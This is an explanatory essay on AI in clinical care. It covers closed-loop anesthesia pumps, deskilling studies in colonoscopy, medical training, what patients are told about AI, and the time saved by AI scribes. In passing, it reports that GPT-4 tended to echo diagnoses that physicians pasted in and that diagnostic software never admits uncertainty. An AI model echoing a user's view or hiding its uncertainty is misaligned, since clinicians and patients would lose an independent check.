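A lower BIS target gives more protection against waking during surgery, but a higher one may spare the patient low blood pressure and perhaps delirium. A patient who once woke during an operation might reasonably want a lower target than the 74-year-old woman, whose main fear is confusion afterward. Software can limit this choice. AsisTIVA aims for a BIS of 45, and Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot accommodate an anesthesiologist's preference for more sedation or more pain relief. ACTIVA lets the anesthesiologist adjust the balance between remifentanil and propofol, although its trial of 139 patients kept that balance fixed.

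The anesthesiologist also chooses the technique, which determines how much the software can do. If an anesthetic gas keeps the patient asleep, AsisTIVA can control only the muscle relaxant. Its approval excludes heart and blood vessel surgery, pregnant women and the most seriously ill patients. In the trial, only two patients in the automatic group had severe disease, the next class down, and anyone with an epidural was excluded. The woman with the weak heart and the epidural would have been a poor match for the trial's patients.

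Deciding when to leave automatic mode is easier if the anesthesiologist sets some rules in advance. They could plan to switch before giving ketamine, when interference lasts more than a minute, or when the patient starts to bleed heavily. Some designs, which *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* calls semi-closed-loop, wait for the clinician to confirm each dose. This keeps the anesthesiologist involved, but someone who has to confirm a dose every 20 seconds will soon do it by reflex.

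An unconscious patient cannot help the anesthesiologist notice a mistake, and rocuronium prevents her from moving even if she begins to wake. If the propofol has leaked into the sheets and the BIS is falsely low, the automated system will not detect the problem. The remaining signs may be sweat, tears or a racing pulse, and a heart drug can mask the racing pulse, so someone has to be watching her face.

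## Keeping the skills needed to work without AI

Anesthesiologists learn to recognize signs of waking in an anesthetized patient's face by giving many anesthetics and paying close attention. A physician who reviews an AI's diagnosis relies on the same kind of experience. If using AI erodes the skills gained this way, the physician will catch fewer of the AI's errors and be less able to take over when it fails. Emanuel and colleagues count this loss as a reason to let AI work alone, but a hospital that wants physicians in charge has to prevent it.

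The University of Wisconsin's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) defines deskilling as losing abilities one once had, never-skilling as failing to develop them, and mis-skilling as learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools. An anesthesiologist who has relied on an automated pump for five years and now adjusts propofol badly by hand is deskilled. A resident (a physician in specialty training) who has only used the pump may be never-skilled. A resident who has learned from the pump to give more propofol whenever the BIS rises, even just after a dose of ketamine, is mis-skilled. Practice may be enough for the deskilled anesthesiologist, but it would reinforce the mis-skilled resident's mistake unless someone pointed it out.

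### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A physician's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and physicians with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 procedures with the new system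 in place. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, and the rate fell at all four centers.

AI was introduced the same winter that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program. The suspension, on January 1, 2022, freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have inspected the bowel faster, but the researchers had no record of inspection times. The waiting-list patients may also have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more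 than a third of patients.

The two centers with the highest initial rates fell the most, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent and the 14 men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, so the women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop while doing only about a quarter of the procedures. Regression to the mean can explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the overall average fell, unless the centers as a group had unusually high rates in the autumn.

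The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. Endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. If they had only become worse at working unaided, their rate with the software should have been at least as high as the earlier one. Either the software could not make up for the loss of skill, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered their later rates both with and without it.

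Physicians with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. A change of habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may keep waiting when the AI is off. That habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

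### Results from Japan and Norway

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese center for three years. Half its endoscopy rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unassisted detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved even in the rooms without AI, while the others stayed about the same. But three years of ordinary practice could have produced that improvement and hidden a small loss of skill. The study also left out novices, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the team included developers of the software. The editorial wrongly attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced endoscopists, although Budzyń's study included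 none.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises the less comforting possibility that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In the Japanese data, those working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. Such distraction would be serious, but an invasive cancer is hard to overlook, so the difference may instead mean that the two groups of patients were less alike than the matching suggested.

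The most useful comparison with the Polish study is a Norwegian trial with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

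| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced group seems to have kept some of its gain, but the three members with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists. In the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after the AI period than before it, with a plausible range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The Polish study's estimate of 31 percent lower odds is outside that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among the Norwegians.

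Both studies can be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after endoscopists stop using the software. The Polish situation is the relevant one for a hospital worried about a sudden breakdown. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in how many of the smallest ones were found. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, which suggests that any loss there mostly involved less dangerous growths.

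None of these studies randomly assigned endoscopists to use AI or go without it. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomized crossover trials and later, in a reply to critics, described their own study as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly rates the evidence for deskilling as a "signal", though it omits the Japanese and Norwegian results.

Deskilling would be harder to spot in anesthesia, which has no routine measure as convenient as the adenoma detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* recommends that residents use simulations to practice finding AI's errors, but researchers have not yet established how much skill anesthesiologists lose by using AI.

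### Learning with AI

Randomized studies have more often examined how AI affects learning skills than how it affects losing them, and some of their results favor AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to assess breast ultrasound scans. Afterward, residents who studied alone averaged 38 points, those who learned with diagnostic software averaged 52, and those taught in person by an expert averaged 54. With about four residents in each group, the trial is too small to show whether the software or the expert teaching worked better, but both groups scored much higher than the residents who studied alone.

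The amount of practice students get may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that medical students who trained with AI on 100 X-rays became better at identifying hip fractures. Students who trained on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a comparison group, but the software they used was also less accurate. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and included only six people.

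Students' high scores while using AI are weak evidence that they have learned. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 students, those with ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. The trial measured how much ChatGPT helped students with the cases in front of them. To find out whether they had learned any rheumatology, researchers would have to give both groups new cases without ChatGPT a few weeks later.

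### "No struggle, no mastery"

Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Dan West of Children's Hospital of Philadelphia argue in *JAMA* (2026) that trainees need to struggle with cases. Desai explains the reasoning in an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*. People learn to solve clinical problems by working through them, so a trainee who reads the answer first skips the work that teaches them. Trainees also need to see many ordinary cases before they can recognize an odd one. Desai says the hard part is noticing when a child who seems to have asthma has something else. Physicians also have to learn to question their own thinking, and a trainee who always starts from the AI's list of diagnoses gets little practice at it.

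Joseph, also a pediatrician, describes a family doctor who was alarmed by a child's loud wheezing and thought the child would need a breathing tube. Joseph found the noise reassuring because it meant air was moving. A child in severe trouble can go quiet. A trainee could read this but might not remember it at the bedside without having listened to many wheezing children.

Cottingham (2026) reports that Nan Liu's team also describes a "calibration deficit", in which learners do not know when to trust an AI's output and when to check it. Fluent answers could make this worse. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) summarizes Graham McMahon's warning that such answers create an "illusion of explanatory depth", so a physician who has read a clear explanation may overestimate their ability to give one.

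The argument that trainees need to struggle rests mostly on general research about learning. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, cautions that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking, and distinguishes AI that delivers answers from AI that asks questions and gives feedback. Without feedback, a resident who works hard on a case but reaches the wrong diagnosis may become more confident in the mistake, because they never hear what happened to the patient. The residents who studied breast ultrasound alone learned the least, although they presumably struggled more than the others.

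### Which remedies researchers have tested

Desai's most practical proposal is "commit then compare", in which the trainee names a diagnosis or an antibiotic before seeing the AI's recommendation. The trainee has to work through the problem alone but still gets feedback, and the patient still benefits from the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues tried this order with physicians but did not test them later without AI, so its effect on skill is unknown. Desai concedes that there is no evidence yet that any of the viewpoint's proposals is the best approach.

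Another approach is to set aside places or times where trainees may not use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the Polish study, recommends the same for practicing physicians, through periods of routine work or simulation with the software off. But after the software arrived at the Polish centers, endoscopists still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without it, and their unassisted detection rate fell anyway. At the Japanese center, which also left AI out of half its rooms, the rate did not fall. If the Polish decline was real, just switching the software off on some days is not enough. Practice might work better if endoscopists found out afterward what they had missed, for instance by running the software on a recording of the procedure.

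Simulated AI failures would show whether a physician can take over, which matters most for drug pumps and other systems that act by themselves. These simulations are still mainly a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found broad support for measures against deskilling, but it collected opinions and did not measure performance.

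Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible for a whole department but slow for one physician. Reliably detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent would take about 825 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and another 825 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the three months before AI, so at that pace one of them would need nearly five years just to establish the starting rate. Testing a physician on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps would take only an afternoon, but it would test only whether the physician notices polyps on the screen, not whether they can steer the camera to bring polyps into view.

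A supervisor can check a trainee's reasoning directly. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a teaching framework called DEFT-AI, which covers the diagnosis, the evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. Desai also suggests using AI to find gaps in a trainee's experience. Two trainees at the hospital showed that its electronic records could reveal which kinds of cases each trainee had seen, so a resident who had never treated a diabetic emergency could look out for one. This adds experience without taking away a tool that may help patients.

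### Skills that can safely lapse

Physicians have given up skills before. Desai notes that pediatricians are now worse at working out which vaccines a child is due, because a computer does it well, and that a generation of trainees has never written a paper order. Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when software reliably takes over part of a task: clinicians practice that part less and can attend to something else, such as inspecting the folds where a polyp might hide. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that fears about calculators in schools proved unfounded, but warns that the comparison is imperfect because AI is moving into judgment, interpretation and communication.

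Joseph points out that an endoscopist whose clinic has the software will rarely work without it. Some arithmetic shows when that is a good reason not to worry. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. Starting from 28.4 percent, endoscopists would then reach 36.5 percent with the software on. Suppose they fall to 22.4 percent with it off, as in Poland. If the software is on for a share f of colonoscopies, their overall rate is

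f × 36.5 + (1 − f) × 22.4

This exceeds the original 28.4 percent once f is above about 43 percent. A clinic whose software works 99 percent of the time would have a much higher detection rate than before, despite the deskilling. But if endoscopists reach only 25.3 percent with the software on, as the Polish group did, no value of f makes up for the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because deskilling may have lowered the detection rates of the comparison groups. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists gained nothing measurable from AI. Before letting a skill lapse, a hospital therefore needs to know how much the software helps its own physicians in ordinary use.

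Averages also do not show the cases in which a physician is the only safeguard. Clinicians can safely lose a skill if they do not need it to detect the AI's errors or to take over when the AI fails.

| Skill | Needed to detect errors? | Needed to take over? | Can it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which vaccines a child is due | Rarely, since staff can check a published schedule | Yes, but the child can usually wait | Yes |
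| Writing a paper order | No | Yes, during a computer outage | Mostly, if staff have a printed form and occasional drills |
| Spotting adenomas | Yes, because the software can miss them | Yes, unless the clinic postpones the examination | No |
| Adjusting propofol by hand | Yes, because the pump can respond to a false reading | Yes, within minutes | No |

When a hospital decides who must be able to do a task without AI, how long the task can wait matters as much as the skill involved. If it can wait until tomorrow, a few people may be enough. But every anesthesiologist who works alone with an automated pump must be able to adjust propofol by hand, because the dose may need to change before help can arrive.

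The test is less reliable for trainees, because a task that looks dispensable may teach them another skill. An experienced physician can probably let software draft notes without forgetting how to reason about a patient, but a resident may learn to reason partly by deciding what belongs in the note. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) describes a residency pilot whose researchers propose that residents master note-writing before using the software, and that they edit every draft it produces.

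## What patients are told and how AI changes the consultation

Patients usually know when an AI scribe is in use, because it records them as well as the doctor to draft a note. Much other clinical AI processes scans and records out of their sight. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 51 patients in Belgium said they did not know whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis.

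### From two parties to three

*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* says the relationship between doctor and patient has become "doctor + AI – patient", with the software on the doctor's side. The doctor has to interpret the AI's output for the patient, as doctors have long done with laboratory results. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, argues that AI makes this much harder because a physician cannot explain the reasoning of a system that nobody can fully inspect. Without an explanation, the patient's consent may not be properly informed.

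Requiring physicians to explain every calculation an AI makes would be too strict. Few physicians could describe the chemistry of a blood test, but they can say how often the test is wrong and what else supports the diagnosis. Patients need similar information about AI. To do more than pass on its output, a physician must be able to tell patients how reliable the AI is for people like them, whether the physician agrees with it, and why.

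*An ethical assessment of professional opinions on concerns, chances, and limitations* (Parchmann, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 experts in medicine, law, ethics and computer science about a planned AI system that would assess older surgical patients and recommend treatment. Some expected the software to become the expert and the physician to become an adviser who explains its recommendations. Others feared that physician and software would settle the plan between them and treat the patient as a mere "data source". Physicians might also blame the software for their decisions. One head physician said it would make life easier, because a physician could say the system had advised an operation that should not have happened.

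These are forecasts about a system still in development, but a preoperative visit illustrates the worry about data. Before the 74-year-old woman with the weak heart has her colon surgery, software can calculate her risk from her record. A hurried anesthesiologist may then ask only for the data the software still lacks. The record may not show that she gets breathless on her own stairs, or that she fears confusion more than pain.

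Patients also bring their own AI advice to consultations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that patients who thought a chatbot's assessment matched their physician's judgment tended to trust the physician more. When patients saw a disagreement, which was uncommon, they rarely sided with the chatbot. Most asked the physician to clarify, reconsidered the chatbot's answer in light of the explanation, or saw another physician.

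Patients who already trust their physician may be more inclined to see agreement between the physician and the chatbot, so the study does not show that chatbots create trust. Agreement can also reassure a patient more than it should. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to repeat diagnoses that physicians had pasted into the chat. A patient who types in her doctor's diagnosis may likewise have it repeated back without an independent assessment.

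It helps if the physician asks what the patient typed into a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that an epidural is the best pain relief after bowel surgery, but she didn't mention that she takes a blood thinner, which can make an epidural dangerous. The anesthesiologist can agree with the general advice and explain that the blood thinner she left out changes it. Dismissing the chatbot altogether would only teach her not to mention it next time.

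### Prostate cancer patients and their physicians

Koshmanova's team surveyed patients with localized prostate cancer at the university hospital in Liège during 2025. The survey described a hypothetical tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and an MRI scan to assess whether a patient needed a biopsy. The team then used the results to plan interviews and focus groups with 16 of the patients. They also interviewed 11 physicians: five radiologists, four urologists and two radiation oncologists.

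Of the 51 patients, 36 agreed that AI can improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer, but only 23 wanted it used in their own diagnosis. Another 23 were unsure and five said no. Of these 28 hesitant or unwilling patients, about half were highly concerned about losing human connection, and nearly as many were highly concerned about who would be responsible for errors. Their concern about a wrong diagnosis was more often moderate, so better accuracy alone might not persuade them.

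In the interviews, patients wanted an identifiable person to make the decision and take responsibility for it. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were more willing to forgive a physician's mistake than one made by AI, apparently because a physician could explain it to them.

The physicians accepted that responsibility but were uneasy about answering for systems they neither design nor control. One radiologist thought the software was not worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and take the blame. Another complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Patients hoped AI would help with complex cases, and physicians saw its value in diagnostic gray zones, but physicians trusted it least in those cases.

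Patients' wish for a responsible physician may partly reflect how interviewers asked about it. They asked whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the developer or both, without mentioning the hospital. The patients also came from one hospital, where physicians and nurses helped recruit them, and most trusted health care institutions. People who have had bad experiences with doctors might care less about having one in charge. Only four of the 51 patients reported that AI had contributed to their diagnosis, so most were judging something they had not knowingly experienced.

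Still, a physician's name on a form would not satisfy patients who want a physician because they want an explanation. This suggests that physicians have to know what the software contributed and why they followed or rejected it.

### How mentioning AI affects trust

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. The versions differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. Participants rated the doctor on a 5-point scale.

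| Average rating | AI not mentioned | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Participants gave lower ratings on every measure whenever AI was mentioned, but the differences between the three uses could be due to chance. A doctor who used AI for paperwork lost almost as much trust as one who used it to choose treatments, so participants seem to have reacted largely to the term "AI" itself.

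Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found a larger effect than Reis's experiment did, among 1,762 US adults in June 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to see a doctor averaged 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used it moderately and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. In Reis's experiment, willingness fell from about 0.65 to 0.54 on the same scale when the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Chen and Cui's description gave ChatGPT as an example, which may have made participants picture a doctor typing symptoms into a consumer chatbot. The effect was smaller among people who often used AI, so it may shrink as more people use AI often.

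A doctor who explicitly rejected AI scored 0.63, well above one whose description did not mention it. Physicians therefore have a commercial reason to advertise that they avoid AI, or to use it without saying so.

How a physician uses AI can also affect patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not clearly change.

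Many participants wrote that they wanted the doctor to decide before looking at the AI's answer. A second experiment, with 570 people, tested whether this order affected trust. Trust averaged about 4.9 when the doctor reviewed the images and the AI's suggested diagnosis together, and about 5.4 when the doctor made an independent assessment first. The higher average was not clearly different from trust in a doctor whose AI only highlighted features.

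The participants in both experiments averaged about 25 years old, and none was a patient facing a real diagnosis. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 189 of 850 respondents who misidentified how the doctor had used AI. Including them hardly changed the results, but if so many people misunderstood this in a short written story, patients in a busy clinic may misunderstand it too.

Patients put more trust in a physician who reaches a judgment before seeing the AI's analysis, but that order is not necessarily more accurate. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored slightly higher than those who answered first, though the difference could be due to chance. A physician who tells patients "I always make up my own mind first" must actually do so.

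### Arguments for and against telling patients everything

Physicians have not usually asked permission to use technology, as Montanari Vergallo and colleagues point out, and patients do not expect a list of the software inside a scanner. But they argue that physicians should be open about AI, because informed consent protects patients' autonomy and trust. Openness also guards against a new kind of paternalism based on the belief that "computers know best".

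There are also practical reasons to tell patients when AI is used. A patient who knows that software used her record can point out errors in it, such as a disease she never had. If she wants a second opinion, she can look for a physician who does not rely on the same model. Patients may also find out later that a physician used AI without telling them, which could damage trust more than telling them at the start. None of the four experiments on trust tested how people react in that situation.

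Several of the Liège physicians had doubts about mentioning AI, and one radiologist feared it would "add confusion to the clarity of our report". Software designed to miss as few cancers as possible also marks many harmless spots, and a patient who sees those marks may worry and ask for a biopsy. But this is a better reason to withhold the raw output than to avoid mentioning the software, since a radiologist can tell a patient that AI helped read the scan without showing every spot it marked.

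The patients disagreed about whether they needed to know that a physician had used AI. One compared the physician to a plumber, whose tools are no concern of the customer. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced a physician's opinion, even if the opinion was still the physician's own. The plumber comparison works only when a tool helps carry out a job the customer has already chosen, not when it helps decide which job to do.

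The loss of trust found in the experiments is a reason to tell patients about the use of AI. If learning about it would lead some patients to choose another doctor, the information matters to their decision, and a physician who withholds it makes part of that decision for them. However, people reacted similarly to administrative AI, which shows that hearing only "we use AI" does little to help them judge their care. Patients need to know what the software did and how the physician checked it.

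The explanation also has to be accurate. In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a family doctor recommended telling patients that "you're using this tool to confirm what your suspicions are". That is honest if the physician already had a suspicion, but it misleads the patient about whose idea the diagnosis was if the software proposed it.

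Telling patients everything has another drawback. If the anesthesiologist lists ten programs, the woman may not notice the one that affects whether she should have the operation. Parchmann's experts also expected consent discussions to use up some of the time that AI saves.

### What to tell a patient before anesthesia

Most patients can ask about a tool while a physician is using it, or tell the physician to stop. But the woman having colon surgery will be unconscious when the pump adjusts her propofol, so she can object only beforehand. The preoperative visit is the time to settle what she needs to know and what the anesthesiologist needs her permission for.

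What a patient should be told about an AI tool depends partly on how much it influences decisions about her care, what harm it could do, and whether she can refuse it without giving up good treatment.

| | Scribe that records the visit | Risk score that shapes the plan | Pump that adjusts propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the decision | Small, unless an error enters the record | Large, if it changes the technique or the case for surgery | Large for each dose, but the anesthesiologist sets the target |
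| Possible harm | Loss of privacy, or a missing allergy | Needless treatment, or needed treatment withheld | Too much or too little anesthetic within minutes |
| Can she refuse? | Yes, and the anesthesiologist can type instead | She can refuse the plan, but the anesthesiologist cannot forget the score | Yes, until she is unconscious |
| What the anesthesiologist owes her | A request for permission | Notice and an explanation, if the score changes the plan | A request for permission, with manual dosing as the alternative |

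The AI scribe has the least influence on a patient's treatment, but clinicians still need her permission to use it because it records a private conversation and she loses almost nothing by refusing. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that only 22 patients declined in a Wisconsin trial, fewer than one in a thousand. Perhaps hardly anyone minded, or perhaps people agree by reflex when a busy clinician asks.

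The risk score is harder to refuse. Suppose an anesthesiologist would have put a patient's risk of a serious complication at 10 percent, but the software puts it at 20 percent, and the anesthesiologist now recommends a smaller operation. The patient should hear both figures, where they came from and why the anesthesiologist favors the higher one, because the choice of operation depends on how much risk she will accept. If the score had confirmed the existing plan, a sentence in the hospital's leaflet would be enough. A sentence in the leaflet is also enough for a blood-pressure alarm, which affects the patient only through the anesthesiologist's response.

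The pump acts directly on her body, and the professional duty of truthfulness includes telling her how much of the work the anesthesiologist will do. It would be enough to explain briefly that a computer will adjust the drug that keeps her asleep, that an anesthesiologist will watch throughout and can take over, and that she can choose to have the anesthesiologist adjust it by hand instead. Because she has a weak heart and an epidural, she should also hear that the main trial of such a system did not include patients like her.

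There is a case for asking patients separately about automated propofol pumps, even though nobody asks permission to use a ventilator. Few hospitals use the pumps, and a patient who refuses one can still have ordinary care from the same anesthesiologist. Ventilators are familiar, and a patient who refused one would often have to give up the operation. The case for asking separately will weaken if the pumps become as common and as well tested as ventilators.

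The conversation should happen days before surgery if possible. A patient who first hears about the pump on the way to the operating room can refuse in theory, but she may feel that she is holding up the team. If a different anesthesiologist will be on duty that day, she should know who it is, since that person will be responsible for what the pump does while she sleeps.

### Minutes saved by AI note-taking

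Supporters of AI often argue that it will give physicians more time for patients. Many of the 28 German primary care physicians interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Mache, Bernburg and colleagues, 2025) hoped it would, but others feared it would make care impersonal. AI scribes are the best test of the claim about time because hospital record systems log how long clinicians spend on notes.

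*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. The Wisconsin trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a scribe at different times. A larger, nonrandomized study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), compared clinicians who adopted a scribe at five US academic centers with colleagues who did not.

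| Study | Clinicians | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 | 9.5 percent less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX Copilot |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour workday |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe | 16 minutes less per eight hours of scheduled patient care |

If a physician sees 16 patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes amounts to one minute per patient. Greater use might save more, since physicians assigned to Nabla used it in only 29.5 percent of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the scribe cut note-writing time in those visits by about a third.

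Clinicians can greatly overestimate how much time AI scribes save. In the pilot study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most participants reported saving hours each week. They may have been describing how relieved they felt rather than how much time they saved. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain such improvements in burnout.

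The measured time saving may also be too high. Physicians in the 238-physician trial reported that the scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes. The logs include only the checking that physicians did, so a physician who approved drafts too quickly would appear to have saved more time.

Clinicians used some of the time they saved to see more patients. None of the five centers in Rotenstein's study required them to book extra appointments, but those with a scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week. They had averaged about 28 visits a week before. If each visit lasts half an hour, the scribe would save them about 28 minutes of note-writing a week, and the extra visits would take up about 15 of those minutes. The researchers did not measure how clinicians used the rest, but suggest that some of it may have gone to answering messages or reviewing records. Work on records outside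 scheduled hours did not clearly fall.

The Wisconsin health system also saved money as it extended the AI scribe to more clinicians. The number using virtual scribes, a service that AI can replace, fell from 250 to 35. Costs fell by $4.4 million, which helped fund a $2 million budget reduction. But clinicians who switch from a human scribe to an AI one may lose time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes a pilot study by Morey and colleagues in which emergency physicians using an AI scribe spent 4.3 minutes in the notes for each adult patient, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

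AI does not necessarily save time elsewhere either. A radiologist in Liège said that reading scans took as long as before because radiologists still looked at every image themselves. A hospital that wants patients to benefit from any time saved would have to reserve it for them, for example by lengthening appointments when it introduces an AI scribe.

### Attention and empathy

An AI scribe could improve a visit without lengthening it, because a physician who does not have to type can look at the patient throughout. In interviews alongside the Wisconsin trial, 20 patients described clinicians as more attentive, with clearer explanations and more open-ended questions. But those 20 came from 856 people the researchers had invited, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured how long the clinicians looked at their patients. Researchers could randomly assign visits to have a scribe or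 not, film them, count the physician's questions, and ask patients a day later what they remembered of the plan.

Some research suggests that AI can also write empathetic replies to patients. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from a public internet forum. Health professionals rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 percent of the physicians'. The people who had asked the questions did not rate the replies, however. The physicians were also volunteers writing brief answers to strangers, so their replies are a poor guide to how they talk to their own patients.

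In Reis's experiment, by contrast, people rated a physician as less empathetic when they learned that the physician used AI. Both results can hold, because readers may find a reply warm when they judge only its wording but value it less once they know where it came from. When physicians send patients AI-drafted messages, disclosing the use of AI may therefore offset some of the benefit of the warmer wording.

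A kind reply is also not enough by itself. If the woman writes at midnight that she is terrified of waking up confused, a chatbot can answer immediately and patiently. But someone on the team also needs to see her message before the operation, because her fear should affect how deeply the anesthesiologist sedates her and who sits with her when she wakes.

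## Who is responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm

Suppose a false reading makes the propofol pump give the 74-year-old woman far too much of the drug. Her blood pressure stays very low for half an hour, and her kidneys fail. Someone owes her an explanation, someone may have to pay for her dialysis, and a medical board may ask whether the anesthesiologist is fit to practice. These are separate questions, and different people can be responsible in each.

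Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame and who should answer to the harmed patient. An anesthesiologist who did everything right still owes the patient an account of what happened. A manager who made that anesthesiologist cover too many rooms may deserve blame even if the matter never reaches a court.

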